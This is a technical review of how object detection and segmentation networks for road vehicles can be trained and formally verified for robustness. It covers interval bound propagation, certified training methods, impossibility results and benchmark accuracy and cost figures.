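# Training object detection and segmentation networks so that they can be formally verified

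## What a verifier must prove about a perception network, and why ordinary training makes it hard

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that its output stays acceptable for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. In a road vehicle, the networks of interest are mostly object detectors and semantic segmentation networks. An object detector takes a camera image and returns candidate boxes, each with four coordinates, a class such as "pedestrian" and a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. A semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel one class, such as road, kerb or vehicle.

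Engineers normally judge detection and segmentation networks by testing. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs on which the output is correct. For detectors, the usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which accounts for missed objects and false alarms at one or more thresholds for overlap between predicted and true boxes. Neither score shows what happens when the same scene is slightly darker or the sensor slightly noisier. Adding test images doesn't solve this, because each image has far more altered versions than anyone could run. A proof can cover all of these versions, but only for specified alterations to a particular image. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of the work on detectors concerns runways seen from a landing aircraft, so applying it to driving is an inference.

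### The property and the perturbation set

The perturbation set contains every altered version of one input that a proof must cover. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) considers three kinds of perturbation. White noise changes each pixel value independently by up to epsilon, a brightness change adds the same amount to all pixels, and a contrast change multiplies them all by the same factor. For a 256×256 colour image, white noise has 196,608 values that can vary independently, while a brightness change has only one.

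For a detector, the property rests on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined area. Two squares of 10×10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 3 pixels, have an IoU of 70/130, or about 0.54. A shift of 4 pixels brings it down to 0.43. Cohen and colleagues define box stability as follows: for every image in the perturbation set, the highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least t with the true box. In symbols,

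min over x in the perturbation set of IoU(top box at x, true box) ≥ t,

with t = 0.5 in their main experiments. They assume that the perturbation does not move the true box, which is fair for noise and lighting and would be wrong for camera shake.

*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024) lists the ways a detector can fail: it can assign the wrong class, put an object in the wrong place, miss an object, or report one that does not exist. Box stability is a modest demand because proving it rules out a badly placed top box but not reports of nonexistent objects.

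The matching property for segmentation is that a pixel keeps its class. If z(p, k) is the network's score for class k at pixel p, and y is the correct class there, then z(p, y) − z(p, k) must stay positive for every other class k and every image in the perturbation set.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property for the whole perturbation set. It is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the output is correct and a verifier has proved that it stays correct over the perturbation set.

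### A worked network

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output score. The inputs could be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, with x₁ anywhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ anywhere in [0.35, 0.55]. The network computes

h₁ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = x₁ + x₂, score = ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(h₁),

where the ReLU, the commonest nonlinear step in such networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The property to prove is that the score stays above 0.6.

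Nearly all current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on every value in the network over the perturbation set. The kind that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one independent interval per neuron. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) gives the rule for one layer, which it credits to Gowal and colleagues. The centre of each interval passes through the weights as usual, the half-width passes through the absolute values of the weights, and the two together give the limits. IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

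The inputs have centres 0.5 and 0.45 and half-widths 0.1. So h₁ has centre 0.05 and half-width 0.2, which gives [−0.15, 0.25], and h₂ lies in [0.75, 1.15]. After the ReLUs the intervals are [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1.15], and subtraction puts the score in [0.5, 1.15]. The lower limit is below 0.6, so IBP cannot verify the property.

Yet the property is true, and the actual range of the score is [0.7, 1.1]. IBP got 0.5 by combining the smallest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with the largest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.6, and no single input can have both values of x₁.

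Linear relaxation recovers part of the loss. It encloses each nonlinear function between two linear ones, so that the limits remain formulas in the inputs and cancellations survive. The ReLU on h₂ needs no enclosure, since h₂ is always positive. The one on h₁ is an unstable ReLU: its input can be negative or positive within the perturbation set. Over [−0.15, 0.25] that ReLU never rises above the straight line 0.625h₁ + 0.09375, which joins its two end points. Substituting the line gives

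score ≥ 0.375x₁ + 1.625x₂ − 0.09375,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side is 0.625. That proves "above 0.6". It does not prove "above 0.65", which is also true.

To prove the stronger claim, the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. If h₁ is negative or zero, the second ReLU contributes nothing and the score is h₂, which is at least 0.75. If h₁ is positive, the score is h₂ − h₁ = 2x₂, which is at least 0.7. Both bounds exceed 0.65. The second case also requires simplifying h₂ − h₁ algebraically, because bounding h₂ and h₁ independently would still give a lower bound of 0.5. Branch and bound applies this approach systematically, splitting an undecided problem into cases such as ReLU on and ReLU off and bounding each one separately.

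| Method | Proved lower limit | "Above 0.6" | "Above 0.65" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.5 | undecided | undecided |
| Linear relaxation | 0.625 | proved | undecided |
| Branch and bound with linear bounds | 0.7 | proved | proved |

The strongest current tools also use the method in the last row. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that linear bound propagation on graphics processors, within a branch-and-bound framework, again gave the best results. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a verifier widely used in this field.

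### How the difficulty grows

One unstable ReLU gave two cases, so k of them can give 2^k, which is more than a billion when k is 30. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every instance. In practice a verifier visits far fewer than 2^k cases, because a bound often settles a case immediately and tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. In a four-neuron example from that paper, solving a linear programme raises one neuron's lower bound from −0.16 to 0, which makes that ReLU stable, so the verifier never has to branch on it.

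Depth can also loosen interval bounds. Suppose a network repeats the layer (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) ten times, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU on. Two such layers in a row double each input, so ten of them multiply the true width of each range by 32. IBP doubles the widths at every layer, which gives a factor of 1,024, so its bounds are 32 times too wide even though no ReLU is unstable. Linear bounds would be exact here. Loose intervals and unstable ReLUs are therefore separate problems, and a training method may fix one without fixing the other.

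The number of ReLUs in a convolutional network grows with image size, because each convolutional layer applies its filters at every position. The runway detector of Cohen and colleagues is tiny by industrial standards, with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. At 256×256 pixels, its layer sizes still add up to about 918,000 ReLUs, more than half of them in the first layer. Halving the image's height and width would remove about three quarters of them. Parameter count is a poorer guide to verification difficulty than the number of ReLUs. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those instances allowed only a single pixel to change.

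The outputs also make verification harder. A verifier must prove nine inequalities for a ten-class classifier, but 589,824 for a ten-class segmentation network with a 256×256 output if the whole mask is to hold, because each of the 65,536 pixels needs nine. Detectors have fewer outputs, but their boxes are hard to reason about because the same uncertainty in a coordinate reduces IoU much more for a small box than for a large one. Cohen and colleagues saw this effect along a landing approach. Under a brightness change of 0.002, their network was unstable while the aircraft was still far from the runway, with a guaranteed IoU of only 0.34 on one image. Distant pedestrians presumably pose the same problem.

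These effects add up quickly on real detectors. Cohen and colleagues had not trained their networks for verification, and plain IBP certified no boxes. With CROWN, a linear relaxation method, and the tighter of their two IoU bounds, they certified 97.2% of runway boxes at a noise level of 0.0004 and 27.8% at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smaller level is about a tenth of one grey step in an 8-bit image. Brightness changes were easier to certify, as would be expected when only one quantity varies. They still certified 66.7% at a brightness change of 0.008, ten times the larger noise level.

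Verification results look worse for segmentation than for box detection. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues, who verified U-Nets, a common segmentation design, that locate key points of a runway. The box detector passed on every image at noise of 2×10⁻⁴, while the segmentation stage did so only at 10⁻⁸. The networks and the properties differ, so the factor of 20,000 is a rough indication at best.

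Verification tools have mostly failed to produce proofs for larger detectors. Raviv and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the medium version of YOLOv5, from a widely used family of detectors, after shrinking the images to 64×48 pixels to fit in memory. Every attempt ended in a counterexample or a timeout. When they switched to the small networks of Cohen and colleagues and encoded the IoU as extra network layers, they obtained proofs at noise of 10⁻⁴ and counterexamples at 10⁻².

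Results were more encouraging in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 instances on a cut-down YOLOv2. That network takes 52×52-pixel images and has a much smaller backbone than the original. The property is also easier to prove than box stability, because it requires only that at least one box still predict the same object with a sufficient score. The network's designers also trained it on attacked images and penalized large weights. Nobody has determined how much of the success comes from this training rather than from the small network and the easier property.

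### Why accuracy does not reward tight bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower a loss that depends only on the network's outputs at the training images. The verifier's bounds depend on how the weights produce the outputs, so two networks can give the same output for every input while one is much harder to bound than the other.

The worked network shows this with a small change. Replace ReLU(h₂) by

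0.95 + ReLU(h₂ − 0.95) − ReLU(0.95 − h₂).

The two expressions are equal for every positive h₂, so the score is unchanged over the whole perturbation set, as are accuracy and any ordinary loss at these inputs. But two unstable ReLUs have replaced one stable one, and the best lower bound the same linear relaxation can reach falls from 0.625 to 0.6, so it can no longer prove that the score is above 0.6.

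Li and Nguyen built a competition benchmark, Relusplitter, on the same idea. According to Ladner and colleagues, the program takes a network and a property and makes the proof harder by generating an equivalent network whose formerly stable neurons are unstable. The two strongest tools still decided all 120 instances, with the time limit tripled for the rewritten networks. PyRAT, which came third overall, decided 94.

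There is some reason to think that ordinary training favours networks that are hard to verify. The neuron h₁ is a crude edge detector that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour. Vision networks need many such differences, and independent intervals handle differences of large, nearly equal terms badly. In a flat patch of road, an edge detector's output is also close to zero, so a little noise can change its sign.

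### Robust, provable and quick to verify

Robustness, provable robustness and quick verification are separate aims. A network is robust on an image if no input in the perturbation set breaks the property, even if no one can prove it. It is provably robust for a given verifier if that verifier can prove it, and quick to verify if the proof finishes within a practical time limit. The network in the worked example is robust for "above 0.65", and branch and bound can prove it, but the methods that need less computation cannot.

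High accuracy does not guarantee even the first aim. One competition benchmark consists of three networks that recognise German road signs, and two of them have accuracies above 95%. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the instances. These networks use binarised weights and only perform classification, but the images were taken on real roads.

Adversarial training aims to make a network robust by training it on the worst perturbed inputs that an attack finds. It does not prove robustness, since a stronger attack may find worse inputs. Certified training aims to make robustness provable by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the perturbation set, or an approximation of that bound.

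Verification can still be slow after certified training. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, all trained this way and each tested on 10,000 images. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems. The timeout rate varied considerably between networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, one network had a standard accuracy of 83.54%, a certified accuracy of 66.04% and timeouts on 6.58% of images. A wider version had a higher standard accuracy, 85.37%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.28% and timeouts on 14.33% of images.

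The figures do not show that the wider network is less robust. If all the timeouts fell on correctly classified images that are in fact robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one. Run one after another, the 1,433 timeouts alone would take more than sixteen days of computing, and that time would be needed again whenever somebody retrains the network.

For two networks of the same designs that had to withstand changes of up to 8/255, verification timed out on only about 1.3% of images, but standard accuracy was about 57%. Fast verification can therefore come with a large loss of accuracy, although the comparison is not clean because withstanding larger changes is itself a harder requirement.

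### What the designer can change

The most direct way to make a network easier to verify is certified training, which includes a bound in the loss. The bound is usually based on IBP, because it takes only as much computation as two runs of the network and can therefore be computed at every training step. The network is then trained to produce tight intervals as well as correct outputs.

A regulariser is a term added to the loss that penalises an unwanted property of the network. It can penalise ReLUs that are unstable over the perturbation set, so that branch and bound has fewer cases to check. It can also penalise large weights or a large Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs.

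The choice of layers affects how tight the verifier's bounds are. Linear relaxation represents a convolution exactly because a convolution is linear. A sigmoid or a maximum over several neurons must be enclosed by approximate bounds, and later layers may amplify the looseness this introduces.

The receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence one output value. If it measures 50×50 pixels, a proof about that output involves 7,500 colour values, whatever the size of the full image. A smaller receptive field or a lower input resolution therefore shrinks the problem for any verifier, but removes context or detail that the network may need to recognise a lorry or a distant child.

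Finally, the output head, which is the network's last layers, turns internal features into boxes or class scores. Cohen and colleagues used a head that returns four coordinates for a single box. A full detector ranks hundreds of candidates and deletes overlapping duplicates, a step called non-maximum suppression, which Cohen and colleagues left to future work. Raviv and colleagues encoded the matching of several boxes to several objects, but they had to approximate a yes-or-no step with a smooth curve, so their verification is not complete for properties that rely on this approximation.

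## Training against interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues introduced certified training with IBP bounds for image classifiers in 2018. Nearly all the results below are also for classifiers, with inputs perturbed by white noise of up to epsilon.

### The loss

The loss builds on the IBP rule from the worked network. For an affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a constant b, an input box with centre c and radius r becomes an output box with

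centre W·c + b, radius |W|·r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. A ReLU never decreases, so the program applies it to the lower end c − r and to the upper end c + r, and the new box runs from one result to the other. At the first layer, c is the image and every entry of r is epsilon.

A classifier's outputs are its logits, one score per class. For the correct class y and each wrong class i, the program needs a lower limit mᵢ on the margin z(y) − z(i). Computing an interval for each logit and then subtracting can make this limit too low, because it ignores how the logits vary together. If z(y) = 3a and z(i) = 2a, with a anywhere in [1, 2], the separate intervals are [3, 6] and [2, 4], which give a lower limit of 3 − 4 = −1. The margin is actually a, which is at least 1. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) avoids this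 problem by folding the subtraction into the last affine layer.

The certified loss is the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, at these worst-case margins:

L_IBP = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes.

No image in the perturbation set can have a loss larger than the certified loss, because each mᵢ is at most the true margin. With a single wrong class and a margin of 2 on the unaltered image, the ordinary loss is 0.13. If the worst-case margin is −1, the certified loss is 1.31, so tighter bounds can still reduce it substantially even though the network already classifies the unaltered image correctly.

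Gowal and colleagues mixed the two losses, in a formula that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, write as

κ · L_ordinary + (1 − κ) · L_IBP.

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls while epsilon rises from zero to its final value. This gradual start is needed because, with random initial weights, the intervals widen at every layer and the certified loss can be very large. The original schedule raised epsilon over hundreds of epochs (passes through the training images). Shi and colleagues shortened it in 2021 with smaller initial weights, batch normalisation (a rescaling of values between layers) and a penalty on intervals that grow too fast. Kaulen and colleagues train for 160 or 260 epochs on CIFAR-10, raising epsilon exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp and linearly after that.

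*BernBRS* (2026), which includes classifiers for German road signs, also uses a schedule for epsilon, but an adaptive one. Epsilon starts at a tenth of its target. After each epoch it grows by a quarter if the network can be certified on at least 80% of a fixed set of 2,000 images, and shrinks by a fifth otherwise. These images come from the test set, so any test accuracy obtained this way is somewhat inflated.

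The same arithmetic can give smaller radii for a brightness change than for noise. If every pixel changes by the same amount, up to epsilon, the radius of a first-layer neuron is epsilon times the absolute value of the sum of its weights, which is zero for an edge detector such as x₁ − x₂. Under independent noise, the same neuron has a radius of 2 epsilon. Training against lighting changes should therefore reduce accuracy by less than the figures below, although those figures are all for noise and so don't test this.

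### Combining attacks with intervals

Training on L_IBP alone produces networks that are easy to verify but classify poorly. Most later methods are designed to recover accuracy while keeping enough interval loss for verification.

CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) uses intervals for the hidden layers but computes the output bounds with CROWN, the linear relaxation method. Its certified loss is β · L_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · L_IBP, where β starts at 1 and normally falls during the ramp. The tighter CROWN-IBP bounds stabilize training in the early epochs, when interval bounds are loosest, and it can then finish with interval bounds alone.

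SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) runs IBP on a small box inside the perturbation set instead of on the whole set. It first attacks the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the perturbation set. SABR then places a box of half-width τ · epsilon around the attacked image, shifting the centre if necessary to keep the box inside the perturbation set. Less error accumulates because the box is smaller. The resulting loss no longer bounds the worst case, since it ignores most of the set, but this does not affect the eventual proof because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the full perturbation set.

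TAPS splits the network instead of the perturbation set. IBP bounds the first layers, and an attack then searches the resulting box for the values that produce the highest loss after the remaining layers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) explains that the attack underestimates the worst case and so offsets some of the intervals' overestimate. STAPS combines this split with SABR's small input box.

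In *Expressive Losses*, De Palma and his co-authors gave these mixtures a common form. They call a loss expressive if one parameter α moves it continuously, and without ever decreasing, from the adversarial loss at α = 0 to the IBP loss at α = 1. The simplest example is MTL-IBP:

(1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP,

where L_adv is the ordinary loss on the attacked image. CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses. SABR also qualifies, with the size of its box as the parameter.

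The share of interval loss can be very small. In the settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 2/255, α is 0.001 or 0.002, and the half-width of SABR's box is 1.2% to 2.9% of the full half-width. At 8/255, α is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the box's half-width is 30% to 50% of the full half-width. Even an α of 0.001 affects training, because L_IBP can be thousands of times larger than L_adv when the bounds are loose.

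Removing the interval term altogether makes the network almost impossible to verify. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, compared two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The one trained only adversarially had a standard accuracy of 88.23% and withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.26% of images, but a branch-and-bound verifier with ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500. The one with an interval term in its loss had a lower standard accuracy, 81.55%, and withstood the attacks on 70.71% of images, but the verifier certified 64.4% of the same 500.

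CC-Dist and AD-CERT both train a student network to imitate a teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for differences between the student's last hidden-layer values and those of an adversarially trained teacher. Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains the student's class probabilities on attacked images to match the teacher's on clean ones, and adds the IBP loss, weighted by α. When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher and verifier, CC-Dist's standard accuracy was on average 1.69 percentage points higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy 3.52 points lower. They concede that further tuning might help CC-Dist.

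Lowering α in AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, a set of 64×64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, raised standard accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply. Too much interval loss therefore lowers certified accuracy as well, because the network misclassifies images it could otherwise have certified.

### Why loose intervals can train better than tight bounds

In experiments, networks trained against linear relaxations have usually had lower certified accuracy than networks trained against intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds. Jovanović and colleagues examined this result in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2022). According to Melis and colleagues, the paper's explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise.

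CROWN's bound can jump when the weights change only slightly. One example is the lower bound on ReLU(h) − 0.2h, with h between about −0.2 and 0.2. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line, usually the line 0 if the negative side of the interval is longer and the line h if the positive side is longer. The line 0 gives a lower bound of about −0.04, and the line h gives about −0.16, so a tiny change in the weights that makes the positive side longer causes the bound to drop abruptly from one value to the other. IBP gives about −0.04 on either side of the switch, so gradient descent works on a continuous function. CROWN's rule is a good choice for many finished networks, but training constantly moves the weights across such switches.

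Smoothness is only part of the explanation, because intervals also change what the network learns. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) starts with networks without ReLUs, where the exact output radius can be computed. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the exact radius is |W₂·W₁|·r, while IBP gives |W₂|·|W₁|·r. Multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values lets positive and negative terms cancel. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius the tightness. Stacking two copies of the earlier layer (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) gives a tightness of 1/2, and stacking ten gives 1/32.

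For two layers, IBP is exact on every box only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, this condition means that the signs of three entries in any two-by-two block of W₂·W₁ determine the fourth. A network that meets both conditions cannot output both the sum and the difference of two pixels, because that requires three plus signs and one minus. If W₂·W₁ is a 10×10 matrix, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely.

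The worked network shows how training moves towards this restriction. If its edge detector has an adjustable weight v, the score is ReLU(h₂) − v·ReLU(h₁). For v between 0 and 1, the true minimum is 0.75 − 0.05v, but IBP's lower limit is 0.75 − 0.25v. Gradient descent on IBP's limit therefore pushes v down five times as hard as gradient descent on the true minimum would. IBP can prove that the score stays above 0.6 only once v is below 0.6, and by then the network has lost more than 40% of its response to the edge.

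Mao and colleagues' experiments on ReLU networks fit this account. IBP training raised tightness until the bounds were almost exact. SABR and similar methods raised it less, by an amount that depended on the size of the propagated box, and gave better results. Training without IBP barely raised it and gave higher accuracy but worse robustness. They conclude that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness, so part of the accuracy lost with plain IBP brings no benefit except a proof that takes less computation.

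The paradox is probably due more to today's training procedures than to tight bounds themselves. De Palma cites recent work showing that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and attempts to smooth the loss so that training can exploit this. If such attempts succeed on larger problems, interval bounds may lose their advantage.

*On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under narrow conditions, IBP training reaches zero certified error on the training set with high probability. The network must have a single, very wide hidden layer, and only that layer's weights are trained. Epsilon must also stay below a limit that shrinks with the cube of the number of training images. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, that cube is 1.25 × 10¹⁴. Above the limit, the proof fails at any width.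 Training can still succeed there in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

### What interval arithmetic cannot prove

The restriction on signs raises the question of whether interval proofs are impossible for some tasks. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove two impossibility theorems in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*.

Their general theorem needs only three points on a line. For any feed-forward ReLU network that classifies them, whatever its depth or shape, there is a valid robustness requirement on these points that interval analysis cannot prove. The theorem requires a proof for every interval strictly inside the region belonging to a point, including intervals arbitrarily close to the region's edge. A network therefore counts as a failure even if interval analysis can prove everything except a thin strip near the edge.

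The second theorem drops this requirement but covers only networks with one hidden layer. Points lie at 2, 4, 6 and so on with alternating labels, and interval analysis must prove that the label holds within a distance α of each point. This is impossible for any such network when there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points. With α = 0.5, nine points are enough to make the proof impossible, although neighbouring intervals are a full unit apart. Mirman and colleagues also show that a network with one hidden layer can always classify such points robustly, so the limitation lies in interval analysis rather than in what the network can compute.

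However, Mirman and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had proved that interval-provable networks can approximate any continuous function. Later work showed that two hidden layers are enough. These results are compatible with the three-point theorem because they allow an approximation to be slightly wrong near a class boundary, which the theorem does not.

Mirman and colleagues seem to overstate their theorems when they present them as an explanation for the gap between certified and standard accuracy. Photographs of a cat and a lorry differ by far more than two grey steps in many pixels, so the perturbation sets of different classes are normally some distance apart. For such data, the approximation theorems suggest that an interval-provable network with several layers exists, but nobody knows how large it would have to be or whether training could find it. The impossibility theorems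 also don't apply to proofs by branch and bound, which doesn't have the same limitation if given enough time.

### Certified accuracy so far

The table gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. All rows use CNN7, a network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers that has become the usual test case. CTBench, a 2025 benchmark, reimplemented the main methods in one library and tuned them by grid search. Rows marked "retuned" come from Kaulen and colleagues and give results for the settings they chose for comparison with CTBench.

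| Method | Source of the figures | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | CTBench | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| IBP | retuned | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | CTBench | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| CROWN-IBP | retuned | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | CTBench | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
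| SABR | retuned | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| TAPS or STAPS | CTBench | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | CTBench | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| MTL-IBP | retuned | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

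Kaulen and colleagues verified their networks with α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Melis and colleagues also used α,β-CROWN, and De Palma used OVAL, a similar branch-and-bound verifier, with up to 600 seconds. The CC-Dist row gives means over six training runs.

At 2/255, every recent method certifies between 64% and 65% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Mirman and colleagues put the best published figure in 2021 at 60.5%, so it has risen by about four points in five years. The narrower of the two competition networks for 2/255, described earlier, did slightly better on both measures than any method in the table. Standard accuracy is still far below that of networks trained only for standard accuracy, which exceeds 95%.

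At 8/255, plain IBP certifies as many images as the newest methods, which mainly improve standard accuracy. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at this radius, 40.39%, but falls well behind on the other two benchmarks. SortNet is a network whose layers cannot increase the distance between two inputs.

Certified accuracy has improved most on TinyImageNet, from about 20% with plain IBP to about 30%. But a network with 40% standard accuracy on 200 classes is far too inaccurate for use in a vehicle. An adversarially trained network of the same design reaches only 47%, so much of the shortfall probably comes from the network's small size rather than the interval loss.

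### How tuning changes the ranking

Every method in the table has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Researchers usually report one setting per method, and they differ on which accuracy to favour. CTBench tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and his co-authors tuned for the sum of the two. One method can therefore look better than another only because researchers tuned it for a different balance, even if both methods offer the same trade-off.

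Kaulen and colleagues compare the whole curve instead. For each method they look for the Pareto front, the set of settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and picks the one with the greatest predicted improvement to try next. They run three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark, varying the learning rate, the length of the ramp, the attack, κ, α, τ and several other settings at once. Running a complete verifier on every trial would take too long, so during the search an image counts as certified only if IBP, CROWN-IBP or CROWN can certify it. They then run the complete verifier on a selection of the best networks.

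The older methods improve considerably. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy is almost nine points higher than in CTBench, and its certified accuracy is nearly four points higher. The search also restored the κ mix, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. For plain IBP at 2/255, three listed settings start κ at 0.98, 0.77 and 0.26 and reach standard accuracies of 75.26%, 71.40% and 69.18%, respectively. Their certified accuracies range only from 54.29% to 55.99%.

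Retuning changes SABR's ranking most clearly. In CTBench, SABR certified fewer TinyImageNet images than CROWN-IBP or TAPS, but after retuning it is far ahead of CROWN-IBP and competes with MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues did not retune TAPS. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the combined front, with SABR better at high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly better at high certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four retuned methods are on the front, including plain IBP, so the ranking there depends on which accuracy the user values more.

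These results also weaken the case for AD-CERT, the newest method. Melis and colleagues claim that it has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks on all their benchmarks, but they compare it with the CTBench figures. The retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67% on TinyImageNet, against 28.19% for AD-CERT. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best retuned MTL-IBP network reaches 64.61%, which is within half a percentage point of AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of that size as noise between training runs. AD-CERT might also gain from the same search.

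An engineer may find the shape of the curve more useful than the winner. The SABR front at 2/255 includes networks with standard and certified accuracies of 83.10% and 60.03%; 81.96% and 64.11%; and 79.90% and 64.49%. The second network's standard accuracy is about one point lower than the first's, but its certified accuracy is four points higher. The third loses two more points of standard accuracy and gains less than half a point of certified accuracy, so few users would want it.

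All these accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. When they instead held out a fifth of the training images for tuning at 2/255, every front got worse. Some of that drop may come from having fewer images left to train on, but an unbiased estimate for a safety case requires a test set that isn't used for tuning.

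### Training cost and image size

IBP adds little computation to a training step, but the attacks in SABR and MTL-IBP add several more passes through the network. Kaulen and colleagues, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor per experiment, report that the search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 96 hours for IBP, 227 for SABR, 237 for MTL-IBP and 318 for CROWN-IBP. If these totals cover all 300 trials, training one network takes about 19 minutes with IBP and 47 minutes with MTL-IBP.

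Training time seems to grow roughly in proportion to the total number of pixels in the training set. TinyImageNet has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and four times as many pixels in each, so it has eight times as many pixels in total. The search for IBP took 758 hours on TinyImageNet, 7.9 times as long as on CIFAR-10, and the search for MTL-IBP took 1,577 hours, 6.7 times as long.

A full-HD camera image has about 506 times as many pixels as a TinyImageNet image. At the same rate, training one MTL-IBP network on 100,000 such images would take around 2,700 hours on one processor, which a company could spread over a few dozen machines. Repeating the full search would take about 800,000 hours. These figures suggest that a single training run is practical but careful tuning is not, though they ignore memory limits and the deeper network that such images would need.

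Verification is harder to scale. With α,β-CROWN, verifying the retuned MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took an average of 47 seconds per image, or more than five days for the 10,000 test images. Plain IBP networks took 7 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds per image, instead of 1,000, was enough to identify the same best settings on CIFAR-10 and cut the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208. The shorter limit helps with choosing a network, but each image still requires branch and bound.

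Much of the recent progress depends on complete verification as the final step. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with the published settings for 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone. The MTL-IBP network certified 50.09% of images and the SABR network 46.29%, compared with 63.24% and 62.84% in the original papers after complete verification. The plain IBP network certified 53.21% with CROWN alone, more than either of them, though its standard accuracy was about 12 points lower. The certified accuracies in the table are therefore unlikely for images too large for branch and bound. Choosing the settings from the start for verification that needs little compute reduces the loss. When the search counted only proofs of this kind, MTL-IBP again offered the best range of trade-offs.

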